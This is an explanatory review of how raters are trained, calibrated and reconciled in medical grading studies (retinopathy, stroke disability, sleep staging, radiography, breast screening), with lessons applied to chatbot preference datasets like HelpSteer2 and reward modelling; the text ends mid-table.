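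Comparing answers to different prompts could also help, because it puts their scores on a common scale. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models learned better from comparisons across prompts than from comparisons within one. However, those judgments came from an existing reward model, and people may find it hard to compare answers as different as a poem and an explanation of income tax.

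Ranking scans by comparing every pair also takes a lot of work, since 50 scans make 1,225 pairs and 70 make 2,415. Jang and colleagues reduced the work with a sorting algorithm that chooses each new pair based on earlier answers. It needed about 209 comparisons for 50 scans and 310 for 70, with no loss of agreement between the technicians. Sorting relies on consistent choices. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the algorithm ranks A above C without a direct comparison, so one mistaken choice can put a scan in the wrong place.

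Preference datasets mostly avoid this burden by comparing only two answers to each prompt, but they lose the benefit of pooling many comparisons. An infant's eye in a full ranking is compared dozens of times, while a response in HelpSteer2-Preference appears in one pair with three to five votes. The reliable rankings in ophthalmology therefore don't imply that single preferences between chatbot answers are equally reliable. A reward model can pool information across similar responses, but only if the raters don't share the same errors.

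Side-by-side comparisons also depend on cut-points if raters have to say how much better one answer is. Suppose two raters both see a gap of 1.5 points in quality. One says "much better" for any gap above 1, and the other only for gaps above 2, so they report different strengths of preference even though they see the same gap. A tie option adds a cut-point too. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, one never called a tie and another did so in more than a quarter of comparisons.

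### When a level is needed

Clinics need a severity level because a doctor has to decide whether to treat each infant. For single cases, Pedersen and colleagues suggest building reference sets that a doctor could compare a new image against. If experts had ranked 31 eyes by severity, five error-free comparisons would be enough to place a new one among them. Someone would still have to choose the point in the ranking where treatment starts. British and Australian eye doctors could agree on the entire order but treat different numbers of babies because they chose different points.

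The networks that Hanif and colleagues trained on comparisons also needed a threshold to give a diagnosis. They produced a severity score between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.5, although the comparisons gave no basis for choosing that value.

Reward training often depends only on the differences between scores, not their absolute level. In one of their methods, Wang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and judged each by how far its score exceeded the average of the other three. If the scores are 2, 4, 5 and 5, the last response has an advantage of 5 minus 3.67, or 1.33. Adding ten to every score leaves that advantage unchanged, so the unknown constant doesn't matter. It doesn't matter when choosing the best of several answers either, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest.

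A developer needs an absolute score to decide whether any of the answers is good enough. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training examples because a score of 3 out of 4 can serve as a minimum for every prompt, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can only identify the best answer to each prompt. Absolute scores also matter when a chatbot should decline to answer. If all four sampled responses invent a medical dose, relative scoring still rewards the least bad one. It can teach the model to admit uncertainty only if one of the samples does so.

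## Trials of rater training and calibration

Anyone who needs absolute grades as well as a ranking can try to teach raters to put their cut-points in the same places.

Training can raise agreement and still make the ratings worse. Suppose an answer reads well but contains a serious error, so the correct grade is 1. Half the raters notice the error and give a 1, while the others give a 4. Two raters picked at random then agree half the time, and half the grades are correct. If a trainer who also missed the error teaches everyone that such answers deserve a 4, agreement rises to 100 percent and accuracy falls to zero. This training would look successful in a study that measured agreement between raters but not accuracy against a reference standard.

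### From written anchors to certificates

Written anchors describe what each grade requires. One anchor for severe retinopathy is more than twenty haemorrhages in every quadrant, which a grader can check by counting. A structured interview also fixes the questions, so raters start from similar information.

Many training programmes add reference cases, which experts have already graded. In "frame-of-reference" training, raters grade these cases, see where they differ from the experts and discuss why. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies from the social sciences in which this method improved accuracy more than other kinds of training did. Another kind of training warns raters about common errors, such as the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every separate score.

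Some psychiatric drug trials require raters to pass a test. In the trials behind *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity*, clinicians rating schizophrenia symptoms had to reach an intraclass correlation (a measure of reliability for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.80 with an expert panel's scores. They also received the panel's reason for each score. In *A new approach to rater training and certification*, Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues put 46 depression raters through an online course and then live practice, because a rater can know a scale well and still interview badly.

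The share of raters who pass training is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion for passing. *Standardized training in the rating of the six-item positive and negative syndrome* (Kølbæk, Dines and colleagues, 2021) reports on 104 staff at a Danish psychiatric hospital who trained with videos of patient interviews. By the end, 72 percent rated acceptably, ranging from 60 percent of nurses to 91 percent of doctors and psychologists. To rate acceptably, staff had to be within two points of the expert score on each item and within six points on the total. Each item is scored from 1 to 7, so when the experts gave a 4, any score from 2 to 6 was acceptable for that item. Agreement among the staff improved on five of the six items, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

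### Structured interviews after a stroke

Researchers have tried to add structure to the modified Rankin Scale more often than to most scales. One version replaces the open conversation with yes/no questions, and another, the Rankin Focussed Assessment, draws on several sources of information. Tvrda and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of the scale with 8,608 patients. Pooled unweighted kappa was 0.55 for the standard interview (13 studies) and 0.94 for the Rankin Focussed Assessment (only two studies). When they excluded studies with a high risk of bias, kappa was 0.52 for the standard interview and 0.73 for an older structured interview.

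These pooled figures compare different raters and different patients. The review also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Seven studies tried a standard and a structured version and reported unweighted kappa for both, and their results conflict:

| Year | Structured version | Kappa, standard | Kappa, structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Structured interview | 0.44 | 0.74 |
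| 2003 | Structured interview | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 2005 | Structured interview | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 2009 | Structured interview | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2009 | Structured interview | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 2012 | Yes/no questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | Yes/no questions, revised | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Agreement was higher with structure in five studies and lower in two. The first study from 2009 is the only one of the seven whose raters had definitely taken the standard Rankin training. Perhaps structure helps mainly when raters haven't otherwise learned a common approach, though one study is very weak evidence for that.

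In an eighth study, from 2010, which also used trained raters, whether a decision tool appeared to improve agreement depended on the statistic used. With the tool, raters gave the same grade 52 percent of the time, up from 30 percent, but weighted kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.57. Kappa could have fallen because the remaining disagreements were larger, or because the tool led raters to put most patients in a few grades.

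Training may explain only part of the difference in agreement between earlier and later studies. Pooled kappa was 0.56 in ten studies from before standard training became mandatory and 0.69 in 18 later ones, but the later studies include those of the Rankin Focussed Assessment, so the interviews had changed as well as the training. For the standard interview alone, a simple average of the published kappas is 0.50 for the six studies with untrained raters and 0.62 for the six with trained raters. The second average falls to 0.55 without one study that reported perfect agreement.

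High agreement didn't guarantee validity either. Tvrda and colleagues cite the Rankin Focussed Assessment, the most consistent version, as a new scale with poor validity in some comparisons, meaning a correlation of 0.60 or less with related measures of stroke. Raters who follow one script may agree partly because they all miss the same things.

### Eight weeks of meetings at an eye hospital

Riotto, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, describe in unusual detail how two graders came to agree. The work belongs to a project called INSPIRED at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Two retina fellows (the paper sometimes speaks of two pairs) reviewed the criteria with a consultant, practised on ten images and then graded wide-angle images of diabetic eyes separately. Each week a spreadsheet highlighted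 their disagreements. The fellows discussed these for an hour, a senior specialist decided where necessary, and the fellows then graded the disputed images again. After eight meetings, kappa had risen on every scale:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes graded | 21 | 50 |
| Kappa, five-grade severity scale | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Kappa, detailed severity scale | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, whether most damage lies in the outer retina | 0.69 | 0.89 |

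The two columns cover different sets of eyes, and a change in case mix alone can change kappa. The later figures may also include images that the fellows had already discussed, in which case the figures partly measure memory. A fairer test would have used images that neither fellow had seen and a control group that practised without meetings. Both fellows also learned from the same senior specialist. If that specialist grades too severely, the fellows may now do so too, and Riotto and colleagues had no outside standard to check this against.

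The fellows agreed much less when they outlined the areas where the retina had lost its blood flow. The intraclass correlation was 0.49 overall and ranged from 0.40 to 0.57 across different parts of the retina. One set of measurements was higher by an average of 0.12, as a share of the retina, which is a large gap given that the average share was only 0.21. The gap suggests a lasting difference in how dark a patch had to be before each grader counted it.

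Riotto and colleagues give no earlier figure for the measured areas, so meetings may have improved agreement on measurements as well as on grades. The two kinds of agreement are also hard to compare, because grades hide small differences that measurements show. Two graders who put the damage at 15 and 25 percent of the retina disagree by ten percentage points but might well choose the same grade.

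### Feedback with and without the experts' reasons

Most feedback tells raters which grades they got wrong but not why. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding the reasons helps. Three retina specialists had labelled 499 eye images and discussed in writing the 170 they disagreed on. The team chose 72 of these and paired images that had caused disagreement for the same reason. Ten less specialised eye professionals labelled one image from each pair, received feedback, and then labelled the other 36. Five saw only the correct answers beside their own, and five also read the specialists' discussions.

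Readers of the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the correct answer in 49 percent of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5 percent for the other group. They were also more likely to say they would label differently in future. But their accuracy improved more than the other group's for only one of the four diseases, a blocked retinal artery, where it rose by 10.6 percentage points compared with 1.7. Their accuracy for diabetic retinopathy stayed at 61 percent.

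The one gain in accuracy could be due to chance. If the training had no effect on any of the four diseases tested, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5 percent threshold would still be about 19 percent. The statistical test also compared pairs of images, so it couldn't rule out that the five people in one group were quicker learners.

The graders' comments suggest that the discussions helped in more than one way. Some graders had overlooked laser scars and decided to look for them. Others had seen the same signs as the specialists but used a different cut-point for hypertensive damage, and planned to change it. Reading the discussions also made graders less confident on the new images, which may be good if they had underestimated how hard such images are.

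### Randomised trials with examiners

Medical schools have tested rater training more rigorously because they depend on examiners who watch and score students performing clinical tasks. *Leveraging feedback mechanisms to improve the quality of objective structured clinical examinations* cites a study in which a different group of examiners would have changed up to 16 percent of pass/fail decisions.

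Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly divided 36 physical therapists into two groups. The therapists scored videos in which an actor playing a student tested a patient's hip muscles. The actors followed scripts, so each of the 15 items had a correct score of 0, 1 or 2. One group had two 90-minute online sessions of frame-of-reference training, and the other studied the scoring guide alone. The table gives weighted kappa between the therapists' scores and the correct ones, so it measures accuracy:

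| Group | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, started below 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Control, started below 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, started at 0.6 or above | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Control, started at 0.6 or above | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant across all 36 therapists, but it was among the 25 who had started below 0.6. The 11 who had started higher gained nothing. A project with a limited budget might therefore test its raters first and train only the weak ones.

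The control group also shows that a before-and-after study can overstate the effect of training. Trained therapists with low starting scores improved by 0.25, but similar therapists without training improved by 0.14. Some of them had probably scored badly the first time by chance, and all of them had practised. Only about 0.11 of the trained therapists' improvement can be credited to the training. The Moorfields study has no untrained group for comparison.

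*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, describes a much larger trial that found less benefit from training. Yeates and colleagues randomised 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance and discussing the benchmark scores. Both groups then scored two new performances, one borderline and one good. Training had no effect on overall accuracy, the main outcome, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and brought outlying examiners closer to the rest. These were secondary outcomes and need confirmation, though accurate scoring matters most for borderline students.

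Training can also make examiners stricter without making them more accurate. In one of the studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, 21 doctors scored videos of medical students, some of them after a 90-minute workshop. The trained doctors gave lower scores, but these were no closer to the experts' scores. In another study, six raters trained for three days and then often scored excellent performances as average. If a whole group moves its cut-points in the same direction, agreement can hold steady or rise while the grades become less accurate. Statistical models can estimate raters' severity, but they can detect a shift by the whole group only with a fixed reference point.

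Rater training has had mostly disappointing results in medical education. Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 controlled studies, ten of them randomised, and found a benefit in four. None of the four studies on technical skills, such as suturing, showed a benefit. Many of the studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. In one, surgeons who took a long course matched the expert grade 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent after a short course, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results give little reason to assume that a particular course works, though they don't show that training is useless.

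### How long the effect lasts

Watari and colleagues still found a benefit after a month, but their follow-up test was easier for the trained group because it used three of the earlier videos, two of which the trained therapists had rewatched and discussed in their sessions. The test just after training used new videos, so it is better evidence that the trained therapists had learned to score unfamiliar performances.

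Vergis and colleagues consider only one of their 14 studies high-quality, a randomised trial of a four-day workshop for doctors who assess trainees. Agreement was still better eight months later, the longest-lasting effect they report. The trial measured agreement, so it doesn't show that accuracy lasted as long.

Raters' scoring can also drift over time, so some projects retrain them on a schedule. In *The Use of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales*, a study of patients with schizophrenia, clinicians attended refresher sessions at least twice a year. Medical schools commonly require refreshers too, but none of the 20 studies in Thampy and colleagues' review tested whether they work.

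Other projects keep checking raters after certification. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* describes five trials in which clinicians recorded their interviews and independent raters scored the recordings, much as committees rescore interviews in some stroke trials. If the gap between the two scores grows, one of the raters has probably drifted. The method can't correct for a bad interview, because the second rater hears only the answers to the first rater's questions.

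A chatbot project could check for drift more cheaply by mixing reference answers into raters' normal work. If a rater's grades differ from the reference grades with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average difference over 20 reference answers has a standard error of 0.8/√20, or about 0.18. A shift of half a grade would be almost three standard errors, enough to notice. The reference answers should change every month, or raters will start to recognise them.

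### What HelpSteer's raters learned

Wang and colleagues published HelpSteer's full rating guidelines, which use several of the clinical tools. Applicants took an English test, then the course and its test on 35 responses. The guidelines describe every grade on all five scales and include five example prompts, each with two or three graded responses. In one example, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that only copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness. At least two people reviewed each rating.

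Some of these anchors give raters more to check than others. On the correctness scale, a response with minor invented facts can get a 2, while a 3 requires that it contain none. A rater can often check this by looking up the response's claims. On the helpfulness scale, a 2 is "partially helpful", a 3 is "mostly helpful" and a 4 is "extremely helpful". The order is clear, but each rater has to decide where "partially" ends and "mostly" begins, relying largely on the graded examples.

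The HelpSteer paper doesn't give the pass mark or the share of applicants who failed, or say whether raters received feedback on their mistakes. It also doesn't compare raters who took the course with raters who didn't, so it can't show whether the course improved the ratings. The rise in kappa that HelpSteer2 reports doesn't show this either, because it reflects how disagreements were handled.

The published scores give one reason to want such a comparison. Correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.85, and the four other scores together explained 73 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Accurate answers may be more helpful, but a halo effect could produce the same pattern because the same rater gave all five scores to a response. Training might reduce that effect or teach raters to expect the scores to move together.

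### Training people's taste

One objection to training preference raters hardly applies to training eye doctors. If raters learn from a guideline that short answers are better, their ratings reflect the preferences of the guideline's author. The raters may then agree closely, and the developer may still describe the author's preferences as human preferences in general.

Medical educators have a similar dispute about what it means when examiners disagree. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the view that at least one examiner has made an error with the view that both may hold legitimate expert opinions. Clinical examinations are mostly based on the first view because they are meant to measure students on comparable tasks. Even so, some of the 16 examiners in the study dismissed the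 benchmark score when they found its justification unconvincing.

A developer can reply that a product needs a stated standard. A tool for emergency doctors may have to give short answers, whatever raters prefer. Users and critics can read and challenge a written standard, but not the unstated tastes of a few hundred contractors. Untrained contractors also may not represent a product's users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer's ratings may reflect American ideas of what is helpful.

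This reply is convincing when the developer wants a fixed standard and says so. It fails if the aim is to find out what people prefer, because the training then changes the preferences the developer wants to measure.

HelpSteer's separate scales suggest a way to avoid much of the conflict. Its verbosity scale runs from succinct to verbose, and neither end counts as better, so raters can learn to apply it consistently without learning to prefer short answers. A developer could train raters thoroughly on descriptive scales like this one and on factual correctness, then ask a broad sample of untrained people which answers they prefer.

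Where a guideline must define what is good, raters could give separate judgments of what the guideline requires and what they prefer. Schaekermann and colleagues' graders seem to have made a similar distinction. Those who read the discussions understood the official answers much better than the other graders did, but were not significantly more likely to agree with those answers.

### A trial for preference raters

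A direct test would randomly assign raters to three groups, all with the same written guidelines. The first group would do nothing more, the second would practise on reference answers without feedback, and the third would practise on the same answers and learn the correct grade and the reason for it. The practice-only group is needed because the untrained therapists in Watari and colleagues' study also improved.

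Everyone would then rate the same new responses, immediately and again after three months, with some responses repeated to measure each rater's consistency. Researchers would record agreement between raters but measure accuracy only on questions with checkable answers. For matters of taste, they would compare the ratings with the choices of ordinary users who had never seen the guidelines.

The size of such a trial depends on the number of raters, since a thousand ratings from five people still reflect only five people's habits. Suppose raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups at the usual significance level. The number of raters needed in each group is

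$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{10}{5}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

Three groups would need about 190 people, slightly fewer than the 200 contractors who rated HelpSteer. The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's ratings and test all three on the checkable questions and on the users' choices. If rater training improved results on the checkable questions but worsened them on the users' choices, the developer would know how far the guidelines had moved the model away from what users like.

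## Studies of how disagreements are settled

Even well-trained raters sometimes disagree, and the project's organizers then have to decide which grade to record. They can take a vote, ask another rater to decide (arbitration), have the raters discuss the case until they agree (adjudication), or discard the case.

Majority voting and arbitration can be equally accurate. Suppose raters check whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two raters will both be right in 64 percent of cases, both be wrong in 4 percent and disagree in 32 percent. If a third rater of the same ability decides the disagreements, the verdict is right 89.6 percent of the time. A majority vote of three is equally accurate, because the third vote matters only when the other two differ. Arbitration requires fewer ratings, since it needs the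 third rater in only 32 percent of cases, and an arbitrator who is right 95 percent of the time would raise the total to 94.4 percent. An arbitrator cannot correct the 4 percent of cases in which both raters are wrong, because only disagreements are sent to arbitration.

### What discussion added to a vote

Discussion can find disease that a vote misses, as Krause, Gulshan and colleagues reported in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on the scale from 0 to 4, each working alone. They then discussed every photograph on which they differed until all three accepted one grade, which became the reference standard. By that standard, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease:

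| Grader | Share of the 210 detected |
|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88.1% |

If the specialists had missed cases independently, a majority vote would have caught about 87 percent, so voting helped about as much as we would expect. Discussion added the remaining 25 photographs, and in 22 of them the majority had seen no retinopathy. Across the whole set, discussion raised 97 of the majority's grades and lowered 16.

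The comparison favours discussion by design, though. The same three people set the standard by discussing, so discussion could not miss anything by that standard. They also discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so a photograph still counts as healthy if all three overlooked its lesion. The evidence for voting is more solid, because voting also helped three ophthalmologists who took no part in setting the standard. Each detected 75 or 76 percent of the 210, and their majority vote detected 84 percent.

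A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority grades and the standard. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, and in 39 the question was whether a mark was disease or an artefact such as dust on the lens. A second look can correct these mistakes. In another 30 cases, the question was whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. In 26, it was how extensive the damage was.

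Discussion also changed how the specialists used the scale. At the start they drew the boundaries between grades differently, and the official definitions didn't always settle whether, for example, a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. They agreed on narrower definitions within the official ones, which removed many of their disagreements. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, they found that some of them had been counting fatty deposits over a wider area than the study's rule allowed. Part of the benefit of discussion therefore came from calibration. A project could get that part with less work by discussing a sample of cases and writing down the rule.

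Krause and colleagues also trained a new grading model, which scored 0.986 at detecting moderate or worse disease, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their earlier model scored 0.942. They used adjudicated grades only to choose the new model's settings, and for only 3,737 images, about 0.22 percent of the number used for training. But the new model also had more training images, a newer design and much sharper input pictures. Sharper pictures alone raised the old model's score to 0.960. The team didn't tune the new model on majority grades, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adjudicated labels.

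The adjudicated grades were more clearly useful for testing. Sharper pictures seemed to improve the models' detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1 percent when the team used the majority grades, but the score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when it used the adjudicated grades. A developer who can afford to adjudicate only a few hundred chatbot answers might do best to choose them from the test set, where mislabelled answers can hide a real improvement.

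### Two panels and the same X-rays

If discussion leads to the right answer, a different group of experts should reach the same answer. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Two separate panels of three radiologists read every image for six findings. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing. A majority vote settled any disagreements that remained after two rounds.

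The table shows how well the two sides agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, under different ways of combining opinions. Alpha is similar to kappa but is better suited to changing groups of raters. "Any reader" means that a panel reported a finding if at least one of its three members saw it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
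| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting beat single readers on all six findings. Discussion clearly improved on voting for fluid and fractures but made little difference for the other four. The panels resolved 88 percent of their disagreements within two rounds, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence that another panel would reach the same answer. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite answers after discussing the image.

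Duggan and colleagues trace the differences between findings to different causes of disagreement. Readers disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked them, and those readers usually accepted a fracture once a colleague pointed it out. Voting works poorly in such cases. If each reader has a 40 percent chance of spotting a subtle fracture, a majority of three will report it only 35 percent of the time, but at least one of the three will spot it 78 percent of the time. Reporting a fracture whenever any reader sees one also passes on every reader's false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture in 5 percent of healthy patients, at least one of the three will do so in 14 percent.

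Readers disagreed about fluid mostly because they used different cut-points. They saw the same faint marks but differed over whether the marks mattered. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but the two panels' cut-points still differed. After discussion, the second panel still reported 25 to 66 more cases than the first for every finding except fractures. Two teams of chatbot raters could likewise each agree internally and still produce datasets with different standards.

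In another case, most of one panel judged a heart to be normal in size. The dissenting radiologist measured it against the width of the chest, and the others changed their minds. The discussion produced new evidence, which a vote cannot do. However, the team had no CT scans or later diagnoses to check the answers against, so the study measures whether an answer is repeatable, not whether it is correct.

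### Disagreements that survive discussion

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines which disagreements experts cannot resolve. The researchers recruited 36 sleep technologists to work in groups of three. Each group classified 30-second windows of a patient's overnight recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. The three depths form an ordinal scale, but the five categories together do not.

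The groups classified 10,349 windows and disagreed on 4,543. The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. They could see earlier votes and reasons but not names, and had to cite a written rule for every decision. After each had taken one turn, 1,667 of the disagreements (37 percent) remained. The three now agreed on 84 percent of all windows, up from 56 percent.

The odds that a disagreement would persist were about 1.8 times higher when the technologists in a group had different levels of experience, and about 2.3 times higher when only some of them had filtered the signal before looking at it. Those who filtered the signal and those who didn't were, in effect, grading different pictures. Chatbot raters could have the same problem if some see a formatted table and others see its raw code.

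Differences over what the recording contained were by far the best predictors of whether a grading disagreement would persist. If only some of the group cited slow brain waves, a sign of deep sleep, the odds that the disagreement would persist were about 167 times higher. Part of this is nearly inevitable, because the researchers took these features from the reasons people gave for their votes, and people who vote differently tend to cite different features. The result still shows where the rules were failing, which a list of conflicting grades would not.

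Settling the disagreements also changed measurements that doctors use. The share of sleep classified as REM sleep fell on average, with changes in individual recordings ranging from a drop of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. No independent test showed whether the original or revised figures were better. The technologists trusted the revised versions more, though one argued for recognising "truly subjective cases" instead of forcing agreement on them.

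Experts who meet in person can agree too easily. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists meet to discuss 30 disputed windows. They reached a unanimous decision on all 30, although they could have declared any of them impossible to settle. The final decisions had a kappa of 0.63 with one technologist's original votes, 0.50 with another's and 0.02 with the third's. The third technologist may have given in to the others, or may have been wrong more often on these windows, which were few and chosen because people disagreed on them. While designing the 2019 study, the researchers watched face-to-face sessions in which the group sometimes favoured its most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. They switched to anonymous written discussion partly for that reason.

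### Committees that rescore stroke patients

In stroke trials, a committee often checks the Rankin scores. This is called "adjudication" in trial reports, but the committee members mostly score alone instead of discussing the case.

The Dutch trial MR CLEAN tested a procedure for removing clots from the brain's arteries. A research nurse telephoned all 500 patients after 90 days, scored their disability and wrote a report that concealed their treatment. Two neurologists scored each report separately, and a third decided the 75 cases where they differed. According to van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, the committee changed 53 of the nurse's scores (10.6 percent), never by more than one grade. Treatment multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 1.60 when calculated from the nurse's scores and by 1.67 when calculated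 from the committee's, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

PRECIOUS, a trial in nine European countries, tested three drugs for preventing complications after a stroke. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) compared local investigators' scores with those of raters who watched recordings of the interviews. Three of these raters scored each of 1,117 surviving patients, and the trial used the middle score, or median. A median suits an ordinal scale because it depends only on the order of the grades.

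The local score matched the median for 74.2 percent of patients. Unweighted kappa was 0.68 and quadratic-weighted kappa 0.92. Agreement was lowest, at 59 percent, for patients whom the committee placed at grade 2, the worst grade usually counted as a good outcome. Even so, using the committee's scores did not change the trial's interpretation. The odds ratios for the three drugs were 1.00, 1.15 and 0.99 with local scores and 0.99, 1.19 and 1.01 with the committee's.

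Rescoring may still be useful. None of the drugs in PRECIOUS had a clear effect, so the trial couldn't test whether better scores would help to detect one, as Sluis and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of scorer mattered more when they reduced the scale to two categories. Local scores put the odds of death or dependency 27 percent lower with metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, and the confidence interval just reached the point of no effect. With the committee's scores, the reduction was 16 percent and the interval extended well past that point.

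In MR CLEAN, rescoring made little difference partly because the nurse disagreed with the committee about as often on treated patients as on the others, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out when the researchers compared the two groups. Mistakes in chatbot ratings cancel in the same way only if they are unrelated to the difference that a reward model is learning.

Central rescoring can also help because the central raters don't know who received the treatment. In REVASCAT, another trial of clot removal that Sluis and colleagues cite, local assessors' scores implied a somewhat larger benefit (an odds ratio of 1.93) than those of a single neurologist who rescored the recorded interviews without knowing the treatment (1.71), though the trial was small. Developers can get the same protection more cheaply by hiding which model wrote each answer.

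### Arbitration in breast screening

British breast screening offers a better test of arbitration, because later diagnoses show who was right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the mammograms of 45,602 women, along with the original decisions of two readers and 39 months of follow-up. New pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules required. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The table compares the result with recalling every woman whom at least one of the original readers had flagged:

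| | Either reader | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer whom readers correctly did not recall | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Cancers originally found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration spared about 2,300 women an unnecessary recall, but it also decided against recalling 56 women who had cancer or later developed it. Measures of agreement can't show whether arbitration did more good than harm, because they don't measure the harm done by each kind of mistake.

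The figure in the table is 100 percent by definition because clinics had found those cancers by recalling the women. New arbitrators in the study looked at the same mammograms and dismissed 26 of the 352. Even experienced arbitrators therefore don't always repeat each other's decisions, though those in the study may have decided differently because no patient depended on their answer.

Warren and colleagues also replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. Together, the first reader and the AI flagged about a third of the cancers that were found only later, roughly twice as many as two human readers had. Arbitration removed most of this advantage and left 8 or 9 percent. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, along with 2,307 false alarms. They often had good reason to overrule the correct recalls, because the AI had marked the wrong spot in 36 of the 84 cases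 with a known location. But in 24 cases they dismissed the recall even though the AI had marked only the cancer. The system drew a box without explaining why, so the arbitrators had little to weigh against their own impression. An arbitrator faces the same problem when a chatbot rater gives a low score without a reason.

The original scores can still be informative after a disagreement is settled. In Norway, two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall the woman, with a third radiologist available if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. In 23 percent of the cancers found at screening, one of the two radiologists had given a 1. Among women whom the radiologists discussed and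 decided not to recall, 3.9 per thousand had cancer diagnosed before the next screening, compared with 1.7 per thousand among women whom both had scored as normal. Most decisions not to recall were right, but keeping only the final "negative" result loses the information in the initial suspicion.

Arbitration also depends on raters working separately at first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* presents evidence that second readers who can see the first reader's decision tend to copy decisions to recall. A copied decision looks like agreement, so the case can go to recall without reaching an arbitrator.

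### How HelpSteer2 handled disagreement

Wang and colleagues used several of these remedies at once when they built HelpSteer2, which contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts:

1. Three raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, scoring the two responses to a prompt one after the other.
2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored the response.
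3. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most.
4. The contractor had people review each rating at least twice. It also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.
5. The team dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10 percent of the samples.

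Responses received 3.41 ratings on average, so about one in five needed the extra raters. By the end, the contractor and the team had excluded about half of all ratings. Quadratic-weighted kappa rose for every quality:

| Quality | Initial collection | After improvements | After the last filter | Rise from the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 |
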